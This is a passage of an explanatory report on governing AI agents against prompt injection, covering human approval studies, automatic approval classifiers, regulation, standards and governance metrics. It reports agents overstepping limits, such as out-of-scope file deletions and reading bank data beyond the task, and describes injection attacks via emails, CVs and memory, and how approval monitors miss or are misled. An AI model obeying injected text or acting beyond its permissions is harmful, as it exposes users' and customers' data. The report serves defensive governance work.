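People approved forbidden actions less often when they had more information. Reorganising the same facts may have reduced these approvals further, but the groups were small and the plausible range includes no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions and took twice as long as with the simplest screen.

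Showing the exact command is not always enough either. *Shall We Approve?* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

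### How people approve in practice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and fatigue cannot explain that rate. To measure attention, a researcher has to include requests that the reviewer ought to refuse.

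In Anthropic's experiment, the research firm that ran it replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a programming session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they do not explain why refusals became rarer. Anthropic also used the result to promote automatic approval.

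People caught more in studies where forbidden actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the actions were forbidden, people refused 45–76% of the forbidden ones. The studies differ in many other ways, but an employee who rarely meets an attack is more like Anthropic's testers than like the participants in these two studies.

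Surveys suggest that professionals know they are not always careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the rest. This is a reason to doubt that warning staff about past attacks will make them read more closely, though knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people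 careless.

People had the same habits before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2012 in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, and an earlier study in which people accepted consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate. Studies of automation describe a related problem, automation bias, where people rely on a system's output instead of checking it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite research in which people also monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks.

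Reviewers can check an AI agent's work actively and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A company therefore cannot judge its reviewers by how active or confident they are.

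### One attack in 50 working days

Suppose the email assistant asks an employee to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 5,000 of these is malicious despite all the other controls. The employee sees an attack about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. Between attacks, they see 4,999 harmless requests, and approving is almost always correct. If they approve an attack and nobody notices, that approval will seem correct too.

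Careful reading took people a median of 33 seconds per request with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. At that pace, the employee would spend 55 minutes a day on approvals, or about 46 hours for every attack they meet. People using that screen also refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the employee would wrongly refuse about 700 requests for every attack. Colleagues and customers would complain long before the first attack arrived, and the employee would probably learn to refuse less often.

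The table shows the chance of approving at least one of five attacks in a year at different detection rates. If we again treat the attacks as independent, this chance is 1 − d⁵, where d is the detection rate.

| Share of attacks caught | Where the figure comes from | Attacks approved per year | Chance of approving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 4.8 | Over 99.9% |
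| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 4.3 | Over 99.9% |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues' best screen | 1.2 | 75% |
| 89% | Anthropic's automatic approval, same commands as its testers | 0.6 | 44% |
| 99% | Invented | 0.05 | 5% |

If the company will tolerate only a 5% chance of a successful attack each year, the employee has to catch about 99% of attacks. People did not come close to that rate in any of these experiments.

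### Fewer requests, undo and second approvers

The company can limit approval requests to actions that are irreversible or send something out. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works roughly this way. Agents may read data and edit files within the user's project without asking. They always need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter their own permissions.

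If the company reduced 100 requests a day to two, and every attack was still among them, one request in 100 would be malicious. The employee could spend nearly half an hour on each without using more time than before. Choosing the two is difficult because every reply from an email assistant is outbound. The company would have to let the assistant send routine replies without approval and ask only about unusual ones, such as those that promise a refund. It would also have to show the employee what data earlier, unreviewed steps had put into the reply.

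Users can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But a user who approves a plan before the agent opens an email cannot know what the email will make it do later.

Letting users set their own rules did not help in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The group blocked about 40% of all unauthorised actions, a smaller share than people who had to approve everything. Choosing "ask" mostly postponed the decision to a moment when they were likely to say yes. In a company, the data owner should therefore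 decide what the assistant may never do.

If an action can be undone, a reviewer can judge it by its results. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed, then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. A language model decides which, though a person could use the same record to decide. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six existing systems.

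Undoing an action cannot recall data that has already left the system, so the team cut off Caper's network access during these runs. The company could correct a wrong delivery address until the parcel ships, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Holding replies for an hour helps only if a person or software checks them during that hour.

A second approver helps if the two people make independent mistakes. In that case, two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of attacks would together catch about 25%, and two who each catch 75.8% would catch 94%. Real pairs would probably do worse, because they see the same screen and each may count on the other. Adding a person to an automatic check may also achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that its software missed. A second approver makes more sense for a rare decision, such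 as temporary access during a product recall, than for 100 requests a day.

Removing a permission works even when the employee approving actions is tired. If the assistant cannot open other customers' records, nobody can approve their disclosure by mistake. But the assistant can no longer do work that requires the removed permission.

### When software approves

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier. The agent can read files and make edits within the project without review, but riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read, so neither can influence the classifier's decision. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check re-examines them. If the classifier blocks three actions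 in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

The second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

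In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which approves actions automatically, the default in Claude Code on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. A company whose policy requires human approval needs to check this setting, because an update could otherwise let software approve actions instead.

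OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue. Only three requests reached a person. In tests with three kinds of artificial injection attack, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attacks, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee.

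An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, was much less favourable. They gave three agents deliberately vague operations tasks, such as a request to delete old files that did not specify whose. The automatic approvers allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These were mistakes on ordinary requests, so the figures do not measure resistance to attackers.

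The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the team added the missing rules, the approvers missed only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Automatic approval still depends on someone deciding the limits and writing them down. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the benchmark's answers, but a company would have to work out its own and might get some wrong.

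### What to leave to a person

The best case for human approval is that people may know things nobody wrote down. A user who asks an agent to delete old files knows whose files they meant, while an automatic approver may have to guess. People can also review a small number of clear proposals well. In *VerificAgent* (2025), 13 of 60 attempts to plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory got past two automatic checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. These reviewers were checking lasting instructions as part of a routine review, which is easier than judging a command in the middle of other work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

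Relying on approval is hardest to defend when a company uses it to justify broad access. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of attacks would reduce the email assistant's expected yearly loss with full access from £500,000 to £432,000, whereas narrowing its access would reduce the loss 200-fold. The company should therefore set the assistant's access as if the employee will approve nearly every attack, and treat any they catch as extra protection.

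For the email assistant, this leaves only a few decisions to a person.

| Proposed action | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Software allows it |
| Send a fixed reply to the registered address | Software allows it, up to a daily limit |
| Send a reply in the model's own words | An employee reads the draft beside the customer's message and the order record |
| Promise a refund | An employee with authority over refunds, after checking the order; a second person for large sums |
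| Reply to an unregistered address | Software blocks it; an employee checks the customer's identity and writes the reply |
| Open another customer's record | Nobody can approve it, because the assistant has no such permission |
| Add a lasting instruction to the assistant's memory | The security team reviews proposals once a week, and none takes effect before then |

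## What do standards, official guidance and law require?

The European laws that bind companies using AI agents do not mention prompt injection, and the standards and guides that mention it are voluntary. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies which customer records an email assistant may open. They mostly require or advise a company to assess its own risks, assign responsibility and choose suitable controls, so a company that follows them all must still make the most important decisions itself.

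### Data protection law and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law that affects the email assistant most immediately. It has applied since 2018 to organisations that handle personal data, and the UK largely kept it after leaving the EU. It requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the safeguards work. Its duties apply however data leaks, so if an injected email made the assistant send one customer's details to another, the company would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

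The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that depend on how AI is used, though a few apply to almost every company that uses AI in the EU. For example, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened in July.

Article 55 of the Act sets cyber-security duties for suppliers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. The Act's cyber-security rules for finished AI systems, such as the email assistant, apply only to high-risk ones. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lists the main high-risk areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and access to essential services. Answering questions about parcels is not on the list. But if the company used an AI agent to screen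 job applications, that agent would probably be high-risk. It would also face the attack David C described, in which an applicant hides an instruction in a CV.

Article 15 concerns the design of high-risk systems, so the duty falls on their suppliers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against a list of threats that includes poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but not prompt injection.

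The general requirement almost certainly covers prompt injection anyway, because an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the system's output. The attack may also count as an input designed to cause a mistake, though a supplier could argue that a model trained to follow instructions made no mistake by following one. Jailbreaks fit less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user.

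Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its attack success rate. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposes yes-or-no evidence of compliance, such as documented error rates and completed robustness tests. A supplier could answer yes after testing only fixed attacks, which may have stopped working on leading models long ago. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., also identifies shortcomings in these provisions. The Act requires the Commission to encourage better methods of measurement but does not define them.

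Article 26 applies to the deployer, in this case the company screening applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company chooses these people, but they must have authority to intervene. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

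### Why the deadlines moved

Neither article applies yet. Lawmakers had set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the July amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Compliance plans written before the amendment may therefore have the wrong deadline.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for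 AI suppliers, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Suppliers therefore have no harmonised test for resistance to attack.

The amended Act also partly exempts older systems. The rules cover a high-risk system already in use when they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers often replace models, but if a new model does not count as a significant change, a CV screener installed in November 2027 could remain outside both articles for years.

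### Standards from ISO/IEC and ETSI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It is voluntary, but independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard requires top management to set the policy and assign responsibilities, but it does not mention prompt injection.

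A certificate shows that the organisation has a working process, but it is weak evidence that a particular product resists attack. A company could assess the injection risk, accept a high attack success rate, record the decision and review it every year, and still pass the audit. Each certificate also has a defined scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product being sold.

In 2025 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a set of requirements specifically for AI security. It grew out of a British government code of practice, and a European standard, EN 304 223, has since succeeded it. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count five phases and 13 principles in the standard, which covers a system's life from design to disposal. The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the ways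 AI security differs from ordinary software security.

The ETSI standard divides duties between developers, system operators and data custodians. The data custodian's role resembles that of the data owner at the example company. One provision allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and only after a risk assessment. An assessor could check this for the email assistant by comparing its account's permissions with the tasks it performs. Batzolis and colleagues consider the standard to be high-level guidance. Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard under that Act.

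### NIST and OWASP

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and recommends that organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate and how to switch a system off. The framework does not name prompt injection, but a 2024 supplement on generative AI does. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework.

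NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology and could be easier to test. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls with supporting guidance. NIST has proposed separate overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and systems of several agents, and offers an annotated outline for predictive AI. If the single-agent overlay is specific enough, an assessor could use it to check each setting of the email assistant's account.

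Other NIST work is at an earlier stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft published on 9 November, classifies attacks and defences to give later standards a common vocabulary. This would help buyers, because a supplier's claim to resist "jailbreaks" may or may not include prompt injection. (The draft often uses "SI", for super intelligence, as recent US documents do where older ones used "AI".) NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which deals with how agents identify themselves, obtain authorisation and communicate.

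OWASP, a community organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its 2025 list for language-model applications, which ranks prompt injection first and "excessive agency", or giving a system unsafe autonomy, sixth. The paper also matches these risks to a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which now has its own entry for prompt injection.

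OWASP has a separate 2026 list for agents. Trent (2026) explains in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the list's first item, "agent goal hijack", covers attacks that redirect an agent through emails, documents or tool results. Trent suggests separating the system's instructions from all outside data, though current models do not reliably maintain this separation.

OWASP's lists are not legally binding, but a customer can write them into a contract. A clause requiring a supplier to "address the OWASP Top 10" would make it hard for the supplier to ignore prompt injection altogether. But the supplier could meet the clause with a weak filter unless the contract also specified a test and a pass mark.

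### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 with cyber-security agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). It is voluntary and names prompt injection. One of its examples is a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

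The agencies describe five classes of risk, each with an invented scenario.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at the start | A customer-support agent relies on old permission decisions, which lets an attacker reach billing and refunds |
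| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider adds a request to delete security logs to an ordinary update instruction, and the agent obeys |
| Structural | Errors or attacks spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents select a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which component or decision caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the cause |

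A single prompt injection can involve several of these classes. For example, a hostile email can manipulate the assistant's behaviour, while excessive privileges give the attacker more to steal and poor logs make the cause hard to find. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, which is consistent with EchoLeak and similar cases.

The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but do not specify which role should own the risk. Singapore's framework is more detailed and divides duties between leaders, product teams and security teams. The agencies also advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

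The agencies also recommend checking every action against policy while the agent is running, using a central policy decision point (software that decides whether a given agent may take a given action). This prevents the failure in the customer-support scenario, where the agent kept using permissions that nobody had checked since start-up.

Suppose the email assistant is handling a message from Anna and asks to open Ben's order. If the decision point receives only the assistant's identity and the requested record, it may approve the request, because the assistant has a valid account and sometimes needs Ben's records. It can refuse only if it also receives the sender's name. The agencies describe this confused-deputy problem, but the runtime checks they recommend mostly concern the agent's identity and authorisation.

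The guidance recommends controls of very different strength. They include hard limits that agents cannot override, short-lived credentials, and logs that agents cannot change. The guidance also recommends a clear order of priority for instructions in the prompt and a second agent to check new tasks, but an injection might defeat both. Because the agencies do not rank these measures, a company could adopt the easiest ones and report that it had followed much of the guidance.

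Organisations should deploy AI systems in phases, increasing access and autonomy over time and reducing them after failures. The example company could let its assistant write only drafts for a month, then send fixed replies, then answer simple questions in its own words. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to start the next phase, but do not set a pass mark.

A month without a successful attack would be poor evidence for expanding access. With the invented figures of 50 attacks a year and a 2% success rate, the company would face about four attacks a month, with a 92% chance that none succeeded. The decision to expand should therefore depend on deliberate tests as well as experience.

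### Does "low-risk and non-sensitive" fit how organisations use agents?

The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This does not match current practice. In their introduction, the agencies themselves describe agents operating in critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA (2026) wrote in its announcement of the guidance that agents were increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

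Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance came out as businesses raced to integrate AI tools into their work. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, described security leaders struggling in September to prevent harm from agents with too many privileges. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers highly capable agents working on long tasks with little supervision, but excludes actions directed by an attacker.

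The agencies also do not make clear whether they mean a permanent limit or a starting point. They use the word "only" in their introduction, but in their conclusion they advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also recommend that several agents as well as a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such work. The conclusion refers to a period before security practices and standards mature, so the limit seems more likely to be temporary.

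The guidance does not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive" either. Telling a customer when a parcel will arrive sounds low-risk, but the assistant may have to read the customer's address. If all personal data is sensitive, the company would have to switch the assistant off. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, looking up the sender's own order could be low-risk, but access to the whole customer database would not be, because the company cannot take back leaked data.

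The limit is most useful as a default. A department that wants to go beyond it should have to show test results, explain why the work needs an agent, and get the risk owner to accept the risk in writing. The agencies also advise considering other solutions for repetitive tasks. An order-tracking page, for instance, might make many of the emails unnecessary without using a language model.

### How the instruments compare

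| Instrument | Binding? | Names prompt injection? | Who has to decide | Main controls | Can compliance be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | No | Organisation responsible for the data | Security suited to the risk, regular tests, breach reports | Regulators can investigate, but there is no standard injection test |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | No | Supplier | Resistance to attack, suited to the risk | Partly; harmonised standards are late |
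| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates and systems | No | Deployer, through people with authority | Oversight, monitoring, suspension, logs | Largely, through records and drills |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Top management | Policies, roles, risk assessments, reviews | Yes, but the certificate covers the management system |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Yes | Developers, operators and data custodians | Limited permissions, testing, monitoring, secure disposal | Partly, one provision at a time |
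| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Only in a supplement | Executives | Risk tolerance, measurement, a way to switch systems off | By self-assessment; no certificate |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Proposed guidelines | They draw on a NIST taxonomy that does | Organisation using the overlay | Security controls adapted to agents | Probably, if the controls are specific |
| OWASP lists | No | Yes | No particular role | Suggested defences for each risk | As a checklist; no certificate |
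| Five Eyes guidance | No | Yes | Risk owner chosen by the organisation | Least privilege, a check on each action, gradual deployment | Partly; there are no pass marks |

### Duties without a point of enforcement

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, argue that official frameworks define obligations but do not establish where in a running system to enforce them. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap". For example, a framework may require approval for important payments without specifying which software checks the amount, how it blocks a payment, or what record would prove that the check took place.

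They propose four questions for deciding where a rule belongs:

- Can the system observe the relevant event before or during the action?
- Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Can the system intervene early enough without defeating the task?
- Can someone later reconstruct what happened from the evidence?

If the answer to the first three questions is yes, software may be able to enforce the rule as the agent acts. The rule "Send order details only to the customer's registered address" passes all three. "Treat customers fairly" is too vague to enforce automatically, so the company needs human judgement, perhaps supported by later checks on a sample of replies. Koch and Wellbrock point out that encoding a vague rule in software may block useful work without making the system more trustworthy.

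Their criticism is fair, but it rests only on a review of 24 sources, and they present no experiment on whether the four questions lead to better controls. The frameworks are also deliberately high-level, because a shop, a hospital and a bank could not sensibly use the same rule for approving payments.

Batzolis and colleagues compare the NIST framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 and make a different criticism. They find that requirements to produce evidence concentrate on distribution and deployment, whereas developers make the most consequential decisions earlier, when they choose training data and shape the model's behaviour. A deployer can therefore have thorough records about a model whose weaknesses it did not create and cannot examine. For prompt injection, though, the deployer's choice of what the agent may access is also highly consequential.

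The best argument for general rules is that they outlast particular techniques. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year before Willison named prompt injection. Article 15's list of specific threats still omits prompt injection, but the broad duty to resist outside manipulation covers it. If lawmakers had instead required a list of forbidden phrases or special tags around untrusted text, companies might now be spending money on defences that attackers can often get past.

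A general duty is difficult to enforce until someone translates it into tests. The EU left much of that work to standards bodies, then postponed the duty when the standards were late. General rules about access can reduce this problem because they do not depend on the type of attack. For example, a rule that an agent can open only the records its task requires would still apply to a new kind of injection, and an assessor could test it today by trying to make the agent open other records.

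### From a legal duty to an auditor's evidence

Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk system to oversee it and suspend it if it may present a risk. To see how a company can produce evidence that it meets this duty, suppose the example company uses an AI agent to screen job applications.

1. **Decision.** The company makes the head of recruitment responsible for oversight and allows any trained recruiter on duty to stop the screener. It sets a trigger for doing so, which is a shortlisted CV containing text that a human reader cannot see.
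2. **Control.** Software compares the text sent to the model with the text visible on the page and alerts the recruiter to any difference. A switch cuts off the screener's access to applications, which then wait for a person.
3. **Record.** The system logs each alert, who responded, when the screener stopped and which applications it had already assessed. The company keeps these logs for at least six months.
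4. **Audit.** An auditor picks an alert from five months earlier and asks staff to retrieve the full record. The auditor also checks the recruiters' training and asks one of them to stop the screener in a drill.

The Act does not mention hidden text or a switch. The company chose them because software cannot determine on its own whether a system "presents a risk". Software can test for hidden text, but this test misses instructions written in plain sight, so recruiters also need authority to stop the screener for other reasons.

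*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and shows their authority, what triggers intervention, how problems are escalated and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It adds that many medium-sized companies have policies for keeping logs but cannot prove that these cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

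Even with all this evidence, the auditor would not know how often the screener follows a hidden instruction. To find out, someone would have to submit test CVs containing harmless hidden instructions and count how many changed the result. Article 26 does not explicitly require the deployer to run that test.

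## How can an organisation tell whether its governance reduces the risk?

An organisation can test whether its controls work by attacking its own AI agents. It is much harder to tell whether its governance has reduced actual harm, because successful attacks on any one company are too rare to show a trend. Surveys of AI governance mostly count policies and controls, and none of the surveys below measures whether these reduce successful prompt injections. Research on ordinary cyber security gives somewhat better evidence that controls prevent incidents, though their effect depends heavily on how well a company applies them.

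### A policy, a working control and less harm

At the company with the email assistant, a signed policy shows that someone decided the assistant may open only the sender's own orders. If a tester tries to make the assistant open another customer's order and the database blocks the request, the control works, at least against that attempt. Neither the policy nor the test shows that fewer customers' details reach strangers, which is the purpose of the policy.

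An organisation's own incident record is a poor guide to whether its governance reduces the risk. If one injection succeeds every four years on average, the chance of a year without one is about 78%, and governance that halved the rate would raise that chance only to 88%.

The company should therefore decide what it will measure before it changes the rules. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *CIOs face a critical gap as AI risk governance falls behind*, points out that it is hard to know whether you are succeeding if you have not defined benchmarks.

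### A loop that ends in changed permissions

For the email assistant, a useful cycle of checks has five steps.

1. **Inventory.** The company lists every agent with its risk owner, model version, data, tools and sources of outside text. Someone also has to search for agents that nobody declared. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) suggests looking at network traffic, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions.
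2. **Attack.** The security team adds a fictional customer to the database, then sends the live assistant emails that try to obtain that customer's address. The testers revise the emails that fail. They repeat the test every quarter and after any change to the model, tools or permissions.
3. **Logs.** The team checks that every tool call it triggered appears in the log. It also reads the refused calls, which may be signs of an attack or, if they affect many genuine customers, of a rule that is too strict.
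4. **Drill.** A manager tells the staff on duty, without warning, that the assistant is leaking data. They have to stop it, withdraw its credentials and work out from the logs which customers the leak affected.
5. **Change.** The results alter what the assistant may do. If a test email obtains the fictional address, the assistant loses access to customer records until a repair passes the same test. If the repair fails twice, the approval lapses and the head of customer service has to apply again.

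Testing the live assistant matters because a test copy may have different permissions. The company should agree the fifth step's consequences before the test, when nobody yet knows whose project will suffer.

### Measures with definitions

The measures below would suit most companies that use agents.

| Measure | Definition | What a bad result should change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Of the agents an independent search finds, the share already on the company's list | Unlisted agents lose access until someone accepts the risk |
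| Lethal trifecta share | Agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, divided by all listed agents | The risk owner removes one of the three or justifies keeping it |
| Reach | The largest number of customer records an agent's account can open in a day | The data owner lowers the limit |
| Attack success | The share of test scenarios in which testers reach their goal within a stated number of attempts | The agent loses the permission that the attack used |
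| Time to revoke access | The time from the first alert in a drill to the agent's last successful tool call | The company repairs the switch or changes who is on duty |
| Age of exceptions | Days since each exception began, with the number past their end date | Expired exceptions end at once |
| Log completeness | The share of known test calls that the log records in full | The company stops treating a clean log as reassurance |
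| Work lost | The share of a fixed set of genuine requests that a control prevents the agent from completing | The data owner reconsiders the rule |

A department can improve some of these figures without reducing the risk. If four of its ten agents have all three parts of the trifecta, adding ten harmless agents to the list cuts the share from 40% to 20%. Splitting the email assistant into one agent that reads and another that sends would also lower the share, although an injection could pass from the first to the second. The company should therefore report the number of agents with all three parts as well as their share, and count connected agents as one.

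The board needs to see the slowest time to revoke access as well as the median. If staff take five minutes in nine drills but ten hours in the tenth, the median is still five minutes.

### What the surveys found

The best-known figures on missing AI governance come from the Cost of a Data Breach report, which IBM (2026) published in July. It covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews in 17 industries, and that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour. The table compares the results with those from the previous year's report, which covered 600 breached organisations (IBM, 2025).

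| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| – no policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| – policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Governance and security teams work together on AI | Not asked | 19% |
| Breach or security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
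| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |

Fewer organisations had no policy at all and more were still writing one, so the rise from 63% to 68% in the share without a finished policy may not mean that governance got worse. The two studies also used different organisations, so the figures do not show how any particular one changed. Ponemon chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, which rules out calculating a margin of error, and the organisations described their own governance. The researchers think their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. If so, the true share without a finished policy may be higher.

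Summaries can misstate which organisations a percentage describes. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the 68% to organisations with an AI-related incident, whereas ComplexDiscovery applies it to all breached organisations, as IBM did with the equivalent figure in 2025. Baker Donelson also reports that 46% of organisations secure the credentials of software accounts in their AI workflows and that 36% of those monitor how the accounts behave, so only about one organisation in six does both.

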